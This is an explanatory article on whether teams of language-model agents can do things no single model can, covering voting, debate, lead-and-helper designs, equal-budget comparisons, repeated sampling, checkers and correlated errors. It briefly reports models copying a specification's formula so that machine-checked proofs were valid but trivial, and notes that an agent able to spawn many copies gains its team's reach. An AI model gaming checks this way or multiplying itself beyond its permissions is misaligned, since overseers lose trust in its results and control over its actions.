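# Whether teams of language-model agents have capabilities that no single model has

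## Models, agents and teams of agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers increasingly run models in teams of many copies that work on one task at the same time, send each other messages and build on each other's results. Some of these teams have written large programs or found mathematical proofs that, as far as anyone knows, no single run of one model has matched. The explanation is disputed. The ability may belong to the team or to the underlying model, or the team may simply have had more computing power.

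Teams have also grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, the model can coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents". Business Today's article *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. Yet many of the tests that developers use to judge a model's abilities and dangers still run a single agent.

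### One call, one agent, one team

A model is a trained set of weights, a very long list of numbers that turns input text into output text. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers also count prices, budgets and limits in tokens. A model's context is the text it can read during one call, and its size is limited. Claude Opus 5, for example, accepts up to 1 million tokens and returns up to 128,000, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless someone puts it back into the context, which is why Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, describes plain models as stateless.

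One example of a small task is finding an error in a long proof. A famous case is the mathematician Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he presented in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a critical gap, according to Anthropic's announcement of a computer-checked proof by a team of Claude agents. Wiles needed about a year to repair the gap. The published proof was 129 pages long.

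The simplest way to give a model this job is a single call. A user pastes the proof into the context and asks for the first wrong step. The model may reason at length before it answers, but it cannot look up a cited theorem or test a formula on a computer, and it does no further work after answering.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop, with its own context, a goal and usually tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) similarly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). In the proof task, an agent might read the first chapter, open a paper that the chapter cites, run a short calculation to test an inequality, save a note and go on to the second chapter. After each step, the surrounding software, called the scaffold, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The scaffold supplies the prompts,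 tools, memory and control flow, and it can be very small. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* includes a scaffold of a few lines that restarts Claude with the same written instructions whenever it stops.

Long jobs are hard for a single agent because everything it has looked at accumulates in its context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that response quality can fall as the context grows, and uses the term "context pollution" for information from one subtask that is irrelevant to the next. An agent that has reached chapter six of the proof may still have its failed attempts at chapter two in its context. Anthropic adds that newer ways of compressing the context are easing this problem, so the point at which a single agent struggles keeps moving.

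A team is two or more agents working on the same task, at least one of which reads another's output. Suppose a lead agent gives each chapter of a proof to a different helper agent. The helper with chapter two reports that the chapter's main lemma holds only for even numbers, and the helper with chapter five reports that the argument there applies the lemma to all numbers. Neither report describes an error, but an agent that reads both has enough information to find one.

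A group of agents does not always use the information its members hold. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options. The evidence all four shared favoured the wrong option, while facts held only by individual members favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models between 17% and 36%.

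An ensemble is any set of model runs whose outputs someone combines, whether or not the runs communicate, so the term covers more than teams. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing teams with single agents, distinguishes the two using "threads", which are sequences of calls in which each call reads only the task and the earlier outputs of the same thread. Someone can use extra computing to start more threads (more samples), lengthen one thread (more thinking) or let a call in one thread read the output of another (more agents). Only the last of these involves communication. So twenty runs are not a team if a simple program counts their votes, but they are part of one if a further model call reads all twenty answers and picks the best.

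### Four common arrangements

Designers connect agents in many ways, and most of the differences come down to who reads what.

With independent runs and a vote, each run reads only the task and writes one answer, and a program returns the most common answer. If eleven of twenty runs give line 212 as the place where the proof breaks, the program returns line 212. This requires answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for a page of free-form criticism. It also works less well the more alike the runs are, because similar runs may well make the same mistake. Anthropic points out that agents differ only in their context, scaffold and underlying model, and that agents that share all three behave very similarly. In one of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents on the same model gave their branch of the code the same name.

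Debate starts the same way, with every agent reading the task and writing an answer. From the second round on, each agent also reads what its peers wrote in the previous round (in some versions, the whole history) and writes a revised answer. An agent that had blamed line 40 of the proof sees that three others blame line 212, and it can check that line before changing or keeping its answer. Both correct answers and popular wrong ones can spread this way. Reading the other answers also adds computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that K agents over T rounds make roughly K × T calls, so five agents over two rounds make ten, and in the second round each agent has four extra messages to read.

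A lead agent with helpers divides the work instead of repeating it. The lead reads the user's request and writes a brief for each helper. Each helper reads its brief and whatever its tools fetch, then writes a short report that only the lead reads. Much of the benefit comes from keeping that report short. In a customer-support example from Anthropic, a helper reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and passes on the 50 to 100 that the main agent needs. In Anthropic's research system, which works similarly, the lead agent saves a plan to memory, starts several search agents in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to send out more. A separate agent then adds the citations.

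The weak point is the lead. Anthropic reports that when early versions of the research system gave briefs as vague as "research the semiconductor shortage", one helper looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the lead as an information bottleneck, because anything one helper discovers that matters to another has to pass through it, and details often disappear in the summaries. In the proof task, the error would go unnoticed if the helper on chapter two left the words "only for even numbers" out of its report.

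Peers that share a forum or a code repository have no such bottleneck, because every agent can read the common store and write to it. Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run) through a shared repository, with no lead agent. Each agent began with an empty context and read the repository and its progress notes to learn what had been done. It claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work, merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the file. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

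The agents stalled on the kernel, however, because it was one huge task with no obvious parts. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got them moving again by changing the scaffold. A new test compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler, which gave different agents different bugs to work on. Peers can also answer each other's messages endlessly without making progress, and Anthropic recommends a time limit or an agent whose job is to decide when to stop.

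Real systems mix these arrangements. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool in which a lead agent creates teammates that share a task list and can write to each other directly. The teammates do not see the lead's earlier conversation, so their brief has to include anything they need from it.

### Whose score, whose ability, whose thinking

A team's success raises three questions that are easily confused but need separate answers: who or what should get credit for the result, whether the ability is the group's own, and whether the group thinks. For example, accounts of the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI published in September 2026 differ on who or what produced it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal "system" in its opening paragraph and later refers to using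 an internal "model" to solve the problem. The headline and opening lines of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credit AI, mathematicians at OpenAI and a group of 10,000 agents.

A test score belongs to the whole system that took the test, whether that is a model alone, a model with tools, or a team. Trott argues that if a model gets its sums right because it can call a calculator, then "LLMs can do X" is at best under-specified, and anyone who expects the same accuracy from the model alone will be disappointed. The same applies to teams. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports two scores for the model on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web: 83.73% as a single agent and 86.57% in a multi-agent set-up. When a team combines different models, the score belongs to the combination. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for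 Fable 5's high cost* describes a team in which Claude Fable 5 plans and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 does the work. Together they reach 96% of Fable 5's solo performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost.

It is harder to tell whether a team's ability belongs to the group or is only the sum of what its members can do, plus more computing. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) sketches a network of agents that can carry out financial analysis although no agent in it can do so alone. Even if that is true, it may be weak evidence of a group ability, because the agents may lack only each other's tools, and one agent with all of them might be able to do the analysis.

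A more common difficulty is that teams use more tokens than a single agent, typically 3 to 10 times as many on equivalent tasks by Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic's multi-agent research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. But Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, and concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens.

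In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instructions. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. These totals are misleading because the separate agents had disadvantages unrelated to communication. The team used about 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents. The separate agents were also confined to the core code, while roughly half of the team's finds lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to find a similar number of flaws per token.

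What the question calls for is an equal-budget comparison, one in which the team and its baseline may use the same amount of some stated resource, such as tokens or money. The baseline is what a single agent, or a set of runs that do not communicate, can achieve. The coordination effect is the team's score minus the best score that non-communicating runs reach on the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses it to split a team's apparent advantage into two parts:

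team − single pass = (team − best non-communicating runs) + (best non-communicating runs − single pass)

Suppose that a single call finds the error in the proof 40% of the time, the best use of separate runs on the team's budget finds it 60% of the time, and the team finds it 65% of the time. The team is 25 percentage points ahead of the single call, but 20 of those points come from the budget and only 5 from coordination. In practice nobody knows how well the best use of separate runs would do, so researchers have to use a baseline they have measured instead. If that baseline is weak, the benefit of coordination looks larger than it is.

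Whether a group thinks is a separate question that scores can't settle. Many researchers use the term "distributed cognition" to mean that several agents divide the cognitive work on one task. Trott gives the example of a crew navigating a ship. It can be useful to describe the crew's collective behaviour as that of a cognitive system, Trott writes, without claiming that the crew has a consciousness of its own. Group cognition is the stronger thesis that the group itself has cognitive states or carries out cognitive processes. Philosophers who defend it often appeal to the parity principle, under which a process outside a person's head is cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside it.

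One can credit the team with the score without deciding whether the team itself thinks. A relay team can hold a world record that none of its runners holds, but this does not imply that the team has a body of its own. Someone who believes that only individuals think can likewise accept that the agents checking the proof found the error as a team: one agent read chapter two, another read chapter five, and a third compared their reports. Measuring the coordination effect would not settle the question either. A positive effect would show that exchanging reports was worth the resources it used, but would leave open whether the exchange was a thought. A negative effect would be compatible with group cognition, since a group could think and still do so badly.

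## What it means to say that a model or a team has a capability

A capability is something a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. Philosophers have long explained human abilities with a conditional: roughly, someone can swim if they would swim if they tried. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, similarly say that a model can do a task if it would usually succeed if it tried, unless conditions were unfavourable. They distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are a system's behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to give instructions for developing a bioweapon and still refuse to give them.

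A model is "trying" to do a task, in the sense used here, if the task explains its output better than anything else does. This need not involve an intention, and changing the input can test it. Suppose a model asked to find the error in a proof answers "line 212". The answer should change if someone repairs line 212 and breaks line 90, but not if someone only renames a variable. A model that answers "line 212" every time isn't looking for errors, and its original answer was correct by coincidence.

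### Prompts, tools and luck

The same model can fail with one prompt and succeed with another, so a single failure is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour whose average score, over many questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training to acquire it. Averaging over prompts is stricter than the conditional account, which counts success with a good prompt and treats a bad prompt as an unfavourable condition.

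The good prompt must not contain the answer, because any model can report the error if the prompt says that it is in line 212. This matters for teams because agents get much of their input from other agents. If a lead agent tells a helper to check whether a lemma holds for odd numbers, the lead has already done part of the work of finding the problem, so the helper's success does not show that it could have found the problem alone.

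When a model uses tools, the question arises of which system has the capability. Trott cites the computational linguist Tal Linzen, who argues that a language model combined with a Python interpreter is no longer a language model. Trott suggests working out which components matter for the behaviour in question. If a model answers by searching the web, these would include the model, its search requests and at least the pages it opened. A claim about a capability is therefore incomplete unless it names the system, which for a team includes all the agents and the scaffold that carries their messages.

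The word "usually" excludes success by luck. A program that prints random characters has a tiny chance of printing a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a limited computing budget. Tasks with a probability of practically zero are out of reach. A task counts as a capability only if the probability reaches a chosen threshold, which separates stable capabilities from "lucky guesses". The model solves the tasks in between occasionally.

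Reliability can also depend on the system around the model. A model that finds a certain proof once in 1,000 runs can't reliably find it in one run, but a scaffold that runs the model 10,000 times and checks every result with a proof-checking program will almost certainly find a correct proof. If a team has proved one theorem, we know it could do so on that occasion, but to know how reliable it is, we would also need to see its failures or its results on similar problems.

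### Capabilities and affordances

What a system can do also depends on what it has access to. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities in a system's environment that let it influence the world, such as internet access. They then distinguish three sets of capabilities:

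- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do with any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances that it could obtain from its present situation.

A chatbot whose weights are in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but lacks the contextual capability, because nobody has loaded it. Another example is a system such as GPT-4 that cannot add two six-digit numbers by itself. If it can browse the web, six-digit addition is a reachable capability, because it can open a calculator page and add the numbers there.

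Teammates can also be affordances. Sharkey and colleagues say that affordances depend partly on the scaffolding that passes one system's output to other instances, and that new affordances don't change absolute capabilities. On this view, an agent that joins a team gains opportunities, much as it would by gaining internet access. But they also count prompts and scaffolding as parts of an AI system, and note that systems in which models feed text to one another have different capabilities from systems without this scaffolding. Both descriptions can be right because the first is of a single agent, whose teammates are part of its environment, and the second is of the whole team, which includes those teammates as components.

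If an agent can start a thousand copies of itself and give each one instructions, whatever that team can do is among the agent's reachable capabilities. It would then be misleading to reassure someone that only a team can do something dangerous, because any one agent could assemble the team. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that developers could restrict this by requiring an agent to ask for human permission before it creates new instances.

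### Four readings of "no single model can do it"

The claim that a team has done something no single model can do has at least four meanings, depending on what the single model is allowed to use.

| Reading | What the team has to beat |
|---|---|
| One call | One answer to one prompt |
| Ordinary run | One agent with its usual tools, working until it stops |
| Equal budget | Any set of runs that do not communicate, on the team's total budget |
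| Any budget | One agent with as many tokens and as much time as it needs |

A team's result can count as a new capability on the one-call reading, which compares the team with a single run of a model, but not on the equal-budget reading, which gives both the same amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works through an example with data that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model and a test, a single run answered 67.0% of the questions correctly, a two-round debate among five agents answered 71.5%, and a majority vote over five separate runs answered 74.7%. If a capability requires a score of 70%, the debating team has one that the single run lacks. But the vote also passes that threshold, with a higher score than the debate and less computation, because it only counts the answers that the five agents gave before debating.

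A claim on the equal-budget reading is easier to refute than to establish. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a baseline rules out a benefit from communication if it scores at least as well as the team while using no more resources. To support such a benefit, the baseline must use at least as many resources as the team and still score worse, and even then the team has beaten only that baseline. No single run is known to have matched a team's proof, which supports the claim on the one-call and ordinary-run readings. Supporting it on the equal-budget reading would require showing that separate runs also fail when together they use as many resources as the team did, and almost nobody repeats a very expensive project to test this.

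### Running a whole team on one machine

The any-budget reading faces an objection, the serial simulation argument, when all the agents use the same model. A model keeps nothing between calls, so one machine can run every agent in turn. It loads the first agent's context, makes one call, saves the result, and then loads the second agent's context. If the second agent writes a message to the seventh, the machine adds it to the seventh agent's saved context. Each call receives exactly the text it would have received in the team, and the same weights process it, so the machine can write everything that the team wrote.

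*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves a version of it for agents that share one visible history, under three conditions. The tools must have the same effects whenever they receive the same inputs. The choice of who acts next must depend only on the visible history and the tools' results. The model must also pick its words by a fixed rule or use the same random numbers in both cases. The proof is by induction. If the histories match before a step, the model receives the same text and has the same probabilities of writing each reply, so the histories also match after the step.

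Real projects can break these conditions. When peer agents share a code repository, which one claims a task may depend on who finishes the previous job a second earlier. A simulated clock can make that order repeatable, but a rerun can't reproduce a website that has since changed or a human colleague who answered a question during the original run.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tested a single agent that played all the roles in one continuous conversation, with each role's instructions added at the end, which is more demanding than switching between saved contexts. The model was GPT-4o mini, and two automatic methods, AFlow and OneFlow, produced the team designs. The single agent matched or slightly beat the team on all six public tests with OneFlow's designs, but did worse on four of them with AFlow's. The largest gap was 3.7 percentage points on HotpotQA, a test of questions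 that require facts from several documents. The single agent was usually cheaper because a model can reuse its calculations for text it has already processed. On HotpotQA, the estimated cost of AFlow's design fell from $1.44 to $0.53. However, these were short tasks, such as school mathematics problems and small programs, so the results are weak evidence about a team that works for days.

The argument also doesn't cover teams of different models, because one model won't reliably write what another would have written. The machine could load both sets of weights, but then it would be running two models. This matters only if mixing models helps, and in a small pilot it did not help much. On DROP, a reading test, a mixed team of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5, while the best team of GPT-4o mini alone scored 83.1 and the best team of Claude 3.5 Haiku alone scored 87.5. The mixed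 team's design came from an automatic search, and a better design might score higher.

When every agent in a team runs the same model, the any-budget reading depends on what "one agent" means. If it means one machine that runs the model and can switch between contexts, the team cannot write anything that one agent cannot, as long as the conditions hold. If it means one continuous context, a team may well be able to do more. The 45 agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws together used far more tokens than Claude Opus 5 can read at once. Even when all the text fits in one context, a model playing each role in turn reads text that the agent with that role in the team never saw, and this may distract it.

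*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for the continuous context too. Under this result, called "conservation of size", any team procedure has a single-agent equivalent that needs the same total computation, up to a constant factor. The single agent writes down which team member's turn it is and then the word that member would have produced, attending only to the text that concerns that member. The theorem shows that some suitably constructed transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) could do this with a large enough context, but not that an existing model could do it when asked.

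It is doubtful whether a machine that switches between contexts counts as one agent. An agent has its own context, so a machine that maintains a hundred contexts and carries messages between them is running a team, one member at a time. The equal-budget reading also depends on treating each context as a separate agent. Calls in one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's threads can read that thread's earlier outputs, so someone could describe a serial replay of a whole team as one long thread. Non-communicating runs could then always match a team of copies on the same number of tokens, and the coordination effect could never be positive. A replay with separate contexts has to count as communication to avoid this result.

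The boundary between a single agent and a team is blurred, because a single agent on a long job may also summarize its work, clear its context and start again from the summary. One workable rule is that a single agent has one context at a time, while a team has several running at once and exchanging messages.

### When one agent would need a century

Even an exact replay may take too long to be useful. About 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, since some agents may have been idle part of the time. Running the agents one after another would therefore take up to about 100 years. A machine ten times as fast would take up to about ten years, so the time depends on the hardware as well as the model.

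How much time a team saves depends on the task. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues distinguish a procedure's size, its total computation, from its depth, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Depth roughly corresponds to waiting time and is at least the size divided by the number of agents. Some tasks come much closer to this limit than others.

Deciding whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones is a task that divides well. With N digits and w agents, the depth, meaning the number of steps that must happen in sequence, is on the order of N/w + log w. If 1,000 agents share a million digits, each agent processes 1,000 of them, and the agents then combine their results in pairs over about ten rounds. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 1,010 sequential steps instead of a million. A question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?"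 doesn't divide this way, because no agent can look up the boss until one has found the friend. In the worst case, extra agents let the team hold more facts but don't shorten the chain of lookups.

Under a deadline, a team that communicates can provably need far fewer agents than a team that only votes. Suppose each agent in the odd-or-even task has time for only about log N steps. N agents that combine their partial results can always get the right answer. If each agent instead reads the whole string and votes, the number of agents needed grows faster than any power of N. Without the deadline, this theoretical gap disappears, because one agent can work through the digits in order with about the same total computation. Real models also make mistakes in long chains of reasoning. In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, agents that combined partial results were more accurate than a vote, especially on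 longer strings.

A single agent might need a century to complete a task. On the conditional account, whether it has the ability to do so depends on whether a century of uninterrupted computing counts as an ordinary condition or a fanciful one. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, the agent has the absolute capability but lacks the contextual one, because nobody is giving it a century to run.

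Whether a slow agent counts as capable also depends on the purpose of the task. A proof is as valid after a century as after four days, so it's fair to say that one machine could find it very slowly. But a forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless next week, so an agent that can't finish it by tonight can't do the task. Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim includes a time limit. For example, one machine may be able to reproduce the proof in a hundred years, even though no single agent could find it in a week.

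### Five kinds of group task

What a team can add also depends on how the task combines its members' work. In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig reports Steiner's classic 1966 list of five types of task. The human examples below are Ludwig's.

| Type | How the group gets its result | Human example | Agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The members' separate contributions add up | Staff each process credit card applications | Agents each translate different files of a manual |
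| Compensatory | A rule combines the members' individual answers | Stockbrokers average their estimates of a future share price | Twenty runs vote on which line of a proof is wrong |
| Conjunctive | Every member must succeed at the same thing | Each member of a mathematics team must solve the problem | Ten agents know a password, and all must keep it secret |
| Disjunctive | The group chooses the best individual result | Designers work separately and enter the best design | Twenty agents write a program, and tests select one that works |
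| Complementary | Members do different parts of a complex task | A research team divides its work | Agents check different chapters of a proof and compare findings |

In additive, compensatory and disjunctive tasks, the members can work without reading one another's output, and a simple program can collect the files, count the votes or run the tests. A large group may do far more than one call, but separate runs on the same budget can do the same, so on the equal-budget reading the group has no new capability. Communication might still improve the individual answers, as debate is supposed to do, but these tasks do not require it.

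Conjunctive tasks, in which every member must succeed, become harder as the group grows. If each of ten agents keeps a password secret 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten keep it secret only about 60% of the time. A group can therefore lack a capability that each of its members has.

Communication can matter most in complementary tasks, because one member may need what another has found. For example, the error in the faulty proof can be found only by comparing the reports on two chapters. But agents can sometimes divide the work without communicating. If each error lies within a single chapter, each agent can check one chapter and a program can combine their reports. Large projects usually mix the types of task. Several agents may attempt the same lemma, with only one needing to succeed, while others work on the parts of the proof that depend on it.

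## What repeated attempts, voting and selection add

The simplest way to get more out of a model is to run it many times independently on the same problem, then have a person or a program choose one of the answers. Separate runs can achieve a lot this way, so a team's communication should get credit only for what it adds beyond that.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a single run finds the error in a long proof with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, these probabilities multiply, and k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one run succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

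1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run independently succeeds with probability p = 0.05, the chance that 100 runs all fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.994. Fourteen runs are enough for a better than even chance of at least one success.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured "coverage", the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. However, the Pythia family of models solved no competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

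Coverage of a whole test rises more slowly than the formula for one problem suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to a small number of problems with a tiny p, the chance of success on a single attempt. If nine problems have p = 0.05 and a tenth has p = 0.0001, a hundred attempts at each will probably solve all nine easier ones but have only a 1% chance of solving the tenth. The tenth needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance.

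Newer models show the same slowdown. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of a set of very hard mathematics problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. These were limits of the models of the time, as Fable 5 has since scored 87% on the same difficulty tiers, although on a revised version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

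### Recognising the right answer

Repeated attempts that produce a right answer give a usable ability only if something can pick that answer out. Anyone can open a four-digit combination lock by trying all 10,000 combinations, because the lock opens when the combination is right. Reports on a faulty proof have no such built-in check. If each of 100 independent runs has a probability of p = 0.05 of identifying the error, the chance that at least one report is right is 0.994. But only about five of the reports will be right, so someone who picks one at random will be right 5% of the time, the same as with a single run.

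Brown and colleagues measured this gap on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with no automatic checker. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. They selected answers by majority vote, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and with a combination of the two, but the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap still appears in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), where doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage of a hard set of geometry problems from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of a trained selection method stayed at about 38%.

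Some problems come with a checker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish proof-checking programs, which never accept a wrong proof, from test suites and judge models, which sometimes accept wrong answers. A checker that rejects good answers mostly makes the search longer. Accepting wrong answers is worse, because it limits accuracy however many attempts are made.

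The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and someone reruns the model until the checker accepts something. The accepted answer is then correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p and f are both 0.05, this is about 0.51. More attempts can't raise it, because they only make it more likely that the checker will accept something. With the same checker, a model with p = 0.5 would reach 0.95. So a weak model needs a much better checker than a strong one to reach the same value.

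Stroebl and colleagues found that weak models are at a further disadvantage. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in a standard coding test, used the test's own checks to select programs, and then ran much more thorough checks on those that passed. The weaker the model, the more of its selected programs were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When they also counted a penalty for each wrong program that got through, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

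A judge model can mark a wrong answer as right because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves. Using a judge also turns separate runs into a team, since the judge reads their output.

Even a perfect proof checker guarantees only that a program meets its specification. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of one set of tasks with 16 separate attempts at each. But some specifications contained a formula that computes the answer, and a model could copy it into its program, which made the proof valid but trivial. Gloeckle and colleagues had to add rules against this copying and used a language model to enforce them.

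### Voting without a checker

When no checker is available, the usual substitute is a majority vote. The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters are independent and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and that probability approaches 1.

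With three voters, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three or exactly two are right. For p = 0.6, this is 0.648. When p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter. The table compares voting with a perfect checker, which needs only one right answer.

| Method | 1 run | 3 runs | 11 runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, p = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
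| Majority vote, p = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Perfect checker, p = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.996 | over 0.999 |

With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more popular than any single wrong answer. If 20% of runs pick the line of a proof that contains the error and the rest are scattered over fifty other lines, a vote over many runs will find the error. But if 30% of runs pick the same valid line because it looks odd, the vote will almost always pick that line instead.

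This explains why voting stops helping so soon. Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions, and a model has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly on 60 of them and a 0.4 chance on the other 40. A single run scores 52% on average. A vote over very many runs gets nearly all of the 60 right and nearly all of the 40 wrong, so its score levels off at about 60%, while coverage approaches 100%.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

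Voters can violate Condorcet's independence condition without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites common causes, such as shared evidence. If a convincing witness lies, the jurors who heard that witness are likely to make the same mistake, even if they vote in secret.

Runs of one model share the same weights, prompt and question. On any one question they are still independent in the sense the formulas need, because each run samples its words separately. But a misleading question lowers p, the chance of a correct answer, for all of them. A model that is right 60% of the time over a whole test may be almost always right on 60% of the questions and almost always wrong on the rest. In that case, a vote of a thousand runs would be almost no more accurate than a single run.

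A simple model shows how much this costs. Suppose that with probability c all copies give the same answer, which is right with probability p, and that otherwise they answer independently. When they all give the same answer, a thousand copies are no better than one. Even if the vote is always right in the other cases, its accuracy cannot exceed

cp + (1 − c)

For p = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the limit is 0.88, no matter how many copies vote. A perfect checker faces the same limit, because it can't find a right answer if every copy gave the same wrong one. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.2, the chance of success can't exceed 0.81, whereas 100 fully independent runs would reach 0.994.

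Copies of one model can give very similar answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured agreement among copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before they communicated. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the copies scored about 0.97 on hard multiple-choice questions and 0.51 on arithmetic problems with free-form answers. These figures include agreement on right answers, so they don't directly measure shared errors, but voting can correct little when the copies nearly always agree.

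In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 18 of 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop" when they could have picked almost any name. In another experiment, several agents titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Neither choice was an error, but both cases suggest that copies of a model will often make the same bad choice when one is available.

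Mixing models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may persist as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

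Statisticians summarize such overlap as an effective number of independent voters. If the average correlation between voters' errors is r, then n voters are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, for example, a thousand voters are worth about ten (*Odds Law*, 2026). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent voters, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent voters with the same individual records would have reached about 94%.

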